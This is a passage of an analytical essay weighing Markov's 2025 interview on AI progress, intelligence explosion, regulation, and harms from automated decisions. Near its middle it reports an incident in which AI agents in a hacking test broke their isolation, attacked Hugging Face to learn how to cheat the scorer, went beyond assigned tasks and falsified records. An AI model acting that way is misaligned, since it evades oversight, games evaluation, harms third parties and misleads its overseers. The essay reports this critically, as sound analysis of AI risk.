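Markov makes a similar argument about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps and can use outside tools. He told Наука и инновации that the idea is not especially new, since the first multi-agent systems appeared in the 1970s, but that large language models gave it a "second wind". Developers now train models to produce control commands along with ordinary text, and other software carries out the commands. Markov compares this to a person multiplying two five-digit numbers, who could try to do it mentally but would normally use pen and paper or a calculator.

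Markov sees breakthroughs in this history as well as slow accumulation. Generative models had existed for a long time, he says, but the real breakthrough came only with the transformer in 2017. He thinks old ideas can remain impractical for decades until some other advance makes them usable, which is roughly what happened to convolutional networks.

### Whether another winter could come

The interviewer asked whether the enormous investment in AI might end in disappointment and another period of stagnation. Markov thought this unlikely because AI is already part of everyday products. He noted that many people use ChatGPT, DeepSeek or GigaChat every day, and that machine-learning models run behind internet searches, smartphone photographs and voice interfaces. He thought some overvaluation, followed by a market correction in one area or another, was probably inevitable. But he did not expect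 progress as a whole to stop, and later in the interview he called a new AI winter impossible.

The present use of AI is a good reason to expect people to keep using it, but a weaker reason to expect investors to keep paying for larger models. Companies could keep selling their existing systems and spend much less on new ones. Expert systems were also in commercial use before their market collapsed. Far more people depend on AI now, so a collapse on that scale is harder to imagine, but present use is not enough to call one "impossible".

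Markov sees limits to the current way of improving models. He distrusts the exponential curves people draw, especially for the number of parameters, because a huge model trained briefly or on very little data will perform badly. Energy production can't grow as fast as the computing power used for training, though he regards this as an engineering problem that new hardware will probably overcome. Digitised data is also growing more slowly than computing power, and he thinks developers could run short of it very soon.

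For now, he says, adding data and computing power is the simplest way to improve a model, but the returns will gradually shrink. He expects developers to respond by getting more from the data they have, and mentions several methods:

- Developers can generate synthetic data, as the GigaChat team did on a small scale for its open model.
- They can change the order in which a model sees its training examples, for instance by moving from easier to harder ones. Researchers call this curriculum learning.
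- They can add noise to a text and train the model to remove it, instead of having it predict the next token. The noise can differ on each pass, so one text provides many different exercises.
- They can have several agents work on a problem together, which uses more computation but doesn't require more human writing.

Markov therefore expects methods to change gradually. His forecast is about technology, though, and a financial AI winter could begin while models were still improving.

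Markov said AI would transform robotics, which SRI had worked on half a century earlier, more than any other field in the next three to five years. His reason was the arrival of vision-language-action models, which represent images, language and a robot's movements in a common form, so that a spoken instruction and a camera picture can lead directly to an action. With these models, he said, developers could see a path to truly universal robots for the first time. He expected factories to still need people to set the tasks, supervise the machines and correct production plans.

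## Markov on AI risk and alignment, 2023 to 2026

Markov's book discusses AI risk and alignment, but the arguments below come from his December 2025 interview with Наука и инновации. He is a director at Sberbank, which is relevant to what he says about regulation and the drawbacks of slowing AI down, though it doesn't make his arguments wrong.

Markov told the magazine that he regards popular fears about AI with great irony. His examples were the plot of *The Terminator* and the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that AI able to improve AI would quickly become far more capable than people. He first said that there were objective reasons to expect such forecasts to fail, but that people should still take them seriously. Later in the interview he called the intelligence explosion unrealisable and "a bit of unscientific fiction".

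### Physical limits

Markov said that some barriers to computing would stand unless scientists revised the whole of physics. He named Landauer's principle, the Bremermann limit (in its modern form, the Margolus–Levitin theorem) and algorithmic complexity. He said these barriers prevent anyone from increasing a system's intellectual power to infinity.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* gives it as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, a warm room, the cost is:

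1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Markov pointed out that the human brain runs on only 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, that is enough energy for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

For comparison, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how much computation the brain's work requires. Carlsmith's main method starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each cell fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing up to 100 arithmetic operations per signal raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance of needing more than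 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

An arithmetic operation usually erases more than one bit, so the limit on operations depends on the design of the computer. Carlsmith's three versions for a 20-watt machine are:

| Assumption | Operations per second | Multiple of 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| One bit erased per operation | 7 × 10²¹ | 7 million |
| 8-bit operations with no intermediate erasures | 10²¹ | 1 million |
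| 8-bit operations with present multiplier designs | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 |

Even the strictest version of the limit would allow a computer running on 20 watts, the power of a dim light bulb, to do 10,000 times as much computation as Carlsmith estimates for the brain. A 100-megawatt data centre uses five million times as much power. Landauer's principle also applies only to erasing information, and in theory a computer could do very long calculations while erasing very little.

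People who have studied the question disagree about how close the brain comes to the limit. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* is a reply to *Brain Efficiency*, whose author considers the brain highly efficient. But even that author, in the discussion under the post, thought a brain-sized model might run on about a kilowatt, and that the extra energy would hardly matter because human labour costs at least 10,000 times more than the energy it uses.

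The Margolus–Levitin theorem sets an even looser limit. A physical system with energy E can pass from one distinguishable state to another at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. Counting all the mass of a kilogram of matter as energy gives a maximum of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps a second, 35 orders of magnitude above Carlsmith's figure.

Algorithmic complexity is a different sort of obstacle. As with Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, the work for some problems grows so fast that a better computer barely helps. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that this argument depends on many questionable premises and doesn't account for how useful a small advantage in intelligence can be. In chess, for example, no engine, Markov's SmarThink included, can search the game to its end, yet the best engines easily beat the world champion.

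The limits Markov names therefore rule out endless growth, which an intelligence explosion doesn't require. Runaway growth that stopped after a few years at a thousand times human ability would satisfy the hypothesis and still be far below these limits.

### Diminishing returns and AI research

A better argument against an intelligence explosion is that progress gets harder as it goes on. The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* combines Landauer's limit with the assumption that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. Simple arithmetic shows that this assumption matters far more than Landauer's limit.

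Suppose an AI system takes 12 months to double in ability, and each doubling also doubles the speed of AI research. Physics does not determine whether each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last or three times as much. At 1.5 times, the second doubling takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take under four years. At three times, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and ten take more than a century.

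The nearer limits Markov cites, energy and data, are relevant to this argument. But he expects engineers to overcome the energy limit, so it can't rule out an intelligence explosion. His case would have to rest on a prediction about the returns to research, and the evidence on those returns has changed since he spoke.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Volume of code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic also said that AI that could design its own successor did not exist yet and was not inevitable.

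METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then spent eleven weeks at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

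The estimate warrants caution because it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder.

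One doubling of speed is not enough for an explosion. The arithmetic above requires the gains to compound, and a year of data is too little to show whether they will. If they do, Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar date for fully self-improving AI, but allows that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. These forecasts could easily fail. Still, the feedback that Markov dismissed as fiction seems to have begun, and "unrealisable" is much too strong for what might follow.

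### The danger of slowing down

Markov's second argument is that deliberately slowing AI down could also be dangerous. He said that good risk management examines every scenario, but people talk constantly about AI escaping control and never about what might happen if society held it back. He thinks humanity could perform a "collective lobotomy" on itself and then perish in some other catastrophe because it lacked the intelligence to respond.

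Markov argues that humanity's destructive power grows faster than its ability to manage that power. In the nineteenth century, nobody could have done irreparable harm to the whole species, even by exploding all the gunpowder in existence. Nuclear weapons changed that, and biotechnology has added new dangers. Biological evolution can't keep pace with technology, and culture can make up only part of the difference. Markov sees AI as the tool that could close the gap, and says that in the face of existing threats it is "on our side".

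He is right that delay has drawbacks. If AI speeds up vaccine development, for example, a slowdown could leave people more exposed to the next pandemic. But the same ability may help someone design a pathogen. Sberbank's own deputy chairman, Stanislav Kuznetsov, forecast in May 2026 that AI would play a part in about 85 per cent of the year's cyberattacks (TASS, *Around 85% of cyberattacks in 2026 will involve AI*). Faster AI development makes the world safer only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do, and Markov offers no reason to think they will.

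AI systems can also cause harm that no user wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of many AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main purpose of the attack seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could cheat it. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. About 7 per cent of the records that METR evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves.

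The setting was unusual, since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The investigators also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. But Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation, notes that by OpenAI's account agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so this was not an isolated lapse. It is hard to describe systems that behave this way simply as tools on humanity's side.

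Markov's nuclear example also weakens his argument somewhat. He credits checks, controls and safety rules with reducing the danger from nuclear technology. These included the test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which restricted what states could build and test. He compares halting progress to braking sharply at great speed, but governments can restrict the most dangerous AI systems while people go on using the rest, much as they restricted bombs and still built power stations.

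### Faulty automated decisions

Markov worries most about more ordinary risks. He fears that organisations will hand decisions to software that makes mistakes, and that the people affected will have no way to challenge those decisions.

One of his examples is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru. It tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified the gender of up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

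Markov describes this as a study of face recognition and applies it to payments and airport check-in. But the systems were classifying faces as male or female, which is a different task from confirming a person's identity, so the figures don't show how often an airport gate would reject someone. His explanation, unbalanced training data, is plausible, but the researchers couldn't inspect the companies' data to confirm it. A 2019 paper by Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and found that the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, which suggests that outside testing helped.

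His other example is Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu that the British Post Office began introducing in 1999. It showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing, and the people who ran the branches had to make up the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and some went to prison.

Markov's account is broadly correct but understates the harm. He mentions one confirmed suicide, whereas the official inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. He also calls the victims employees, though most were self-employed sub-postmasters. He says the company consistently refused an audit, but it hired independent accountants in 2012 and ended their work in 2015, after they had begun to report problems.

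Horizon was ordinary software with no machine learning, and both the Post Office and the courts trusted it over the sub-postmasters. This supports Markov's point that automated decisions can ruin lives without superintelligence, but it also means the remedy isn't specific to AI.

That last fact complicates Markov's next comparison. He imagines a bank refusing a loan because someone mistyped the customer's date of birth. He says that such a refusal can affect a life as much as a court's verdict, but that a defendant at least has access to the evidence, a lawyer and an adversarial trial. The sub-postmasters had trials, but they lost because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

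Markov proposes transparent algorithms, checks on data and a system for appealing against algorithmic decisions. He cites driverless vehicles, which must pass a serious certification procedure, as an example to follow. He would also like criteria that rule out any possibility of error, but no machine-learning system can meet them. Appeals are the most useful of these ideas, provided that whoever hears them can examine the decision-making system's records and test how it works.

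Some rights to challenge automated decisions already exist. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest many fully automated decisions and to have a human review them. Article 16 of Russia's 2006 law on personal data requires an organisation to explain how it makes such decisions and to consider objections within 30 days. Markov's complaint is fairer as a description of practice than of the law, since few customers know these rights or have the expertise to use them.

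The question is pressing at Sberbank, Markov's employer. Its chief executive, Herman Gref, said in February 2026 that AI made 99.9 per cent of the bank's decisions about individuals and about 75 per cent of those about companies, according to Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026). If one in a thousand decisions were wrong, a bank that made ten million would get 10,000 wrong. Markov deserves credit for using a wrongly refused loan as his example, since his employer might prefer not to discuss it.

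None of this is evidence about whether more capable AI could escape control. Faulty decisions have already done documented harm, which is a strong reason to address them now. The July attack is a reason to work on both problems.

### Four approaches to regulation

Markov finds the idea of a single law on AI absurd. He replaces "artificial intelligence" with "matrix multiplication", the arithmetic behind neural networks, and asks how a law regulating that would sound. He prefers rules for particular uses, as in the United States, where federal agencies issue standards and individual states pass their own laws. His description of the United States was broadly accurate in 2025, although California had already passed a law that September covering the most powerful models regardless of use.

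Markov's harshest criticism is for the EU's AI Act. He calls it a gigantic document of several hundred pages and says that language models would never appear if developers obeyed all of it. The Act takes up 144 pages in the EU's Official Journal. Most of its duties depend on how someone uses AI, which is the approach Markov recommends. For instance, it classifies scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which covers his own example of the bank.

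The Act does contain separate rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for complying with them and kept releasing models. Meta refused to sign. So the claim that compliance would prevent such models from existing is wrong, though the EU could not enforce these rules until August 2026.

Markov also says that Europe makes exceptions for its own developers, such as the French company Mistral, and uses the law against foreigners. The Act has no exception for European companies, though it relaxes some duties for models released under open licences, wherever their makers are based, unless the models pose systemic risks. His suspicion has some basis, because France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules in late 2023 and Mistral lobbied for them. His complaint that the law is half-baked has more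 support, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

Markov says China sets out goals and principles but has almost no penalties apart from blocking a service that fails to correct violations. This understates the rules. The 2023 measures he cites refer to China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, which carry heavy fines. The measures also require many public services to pass a security assessment before launch and to produce content that upholds "core socialist values".

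Markov considers the Russian approach close to the American one, but with more self-regulation. He praises the Artificial Intelligence Alliance, whose members commit to common standards, and suggests that such bodies might eventually issue licences in sensitive fields. He says self-regulation can adapt faster than legislation. But the chairman of the Alliance's supervisory board is Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman (Artificial Intelligence Alliance, *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions*, 2026). If the Alliance gained the power to license AI, an executive of one of Russia's largest developers would help oversee the licensing of its competitors.

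### Whose values

The interviewer then asked whose "moral map" developers should use to align AI if people don't agree on what goodness, justice and truth are. She called this one of the central problems.

Markov answered that many proposals for regulation are naive because the people who write them don't understand the technology. If someone had told the makers of Photoshop to prevent users from drawing anything illegal or offensive, he said, the program would never have appeared. He added that people can draw an unethical picture with a pencil or paint one on a fence, yet nobody concludes that society should restrict pencils and paint. He also spoke about the danger of slowing AI down.

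This is a somewhat persuasive argument against holding toolmakers responsible for everything users do. But Photoshop has for many years blocked users from opening images of many banknotes, so a narrow restriction doesn't necessarily make a product fail.

But that didn't answer the interviewer's question. Unlike Photoshop, a chatbot has to respond when someone asks about abortion, a war or a family quarrel, and its developers influence the answer whether they mean to or not. At Sber, somebody chose the standards for GigaChat's annotators and its filter. Markov doesn't say who should choose such standards, or what a developer should do when users, governments and the developer's own staff disagree.

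The pencil analogy fits agents even less well, because an agent works out many of its own steps towards a goal. At the end of the interview, Markov compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or break someone's skull, and said that the outcome depends entirely on people. But the people using the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not asked for the attack. Developers need a reliable way to make an agent follow any values before anyone can choose whose values it should follow, and the analogy doesn't help with that problem either.
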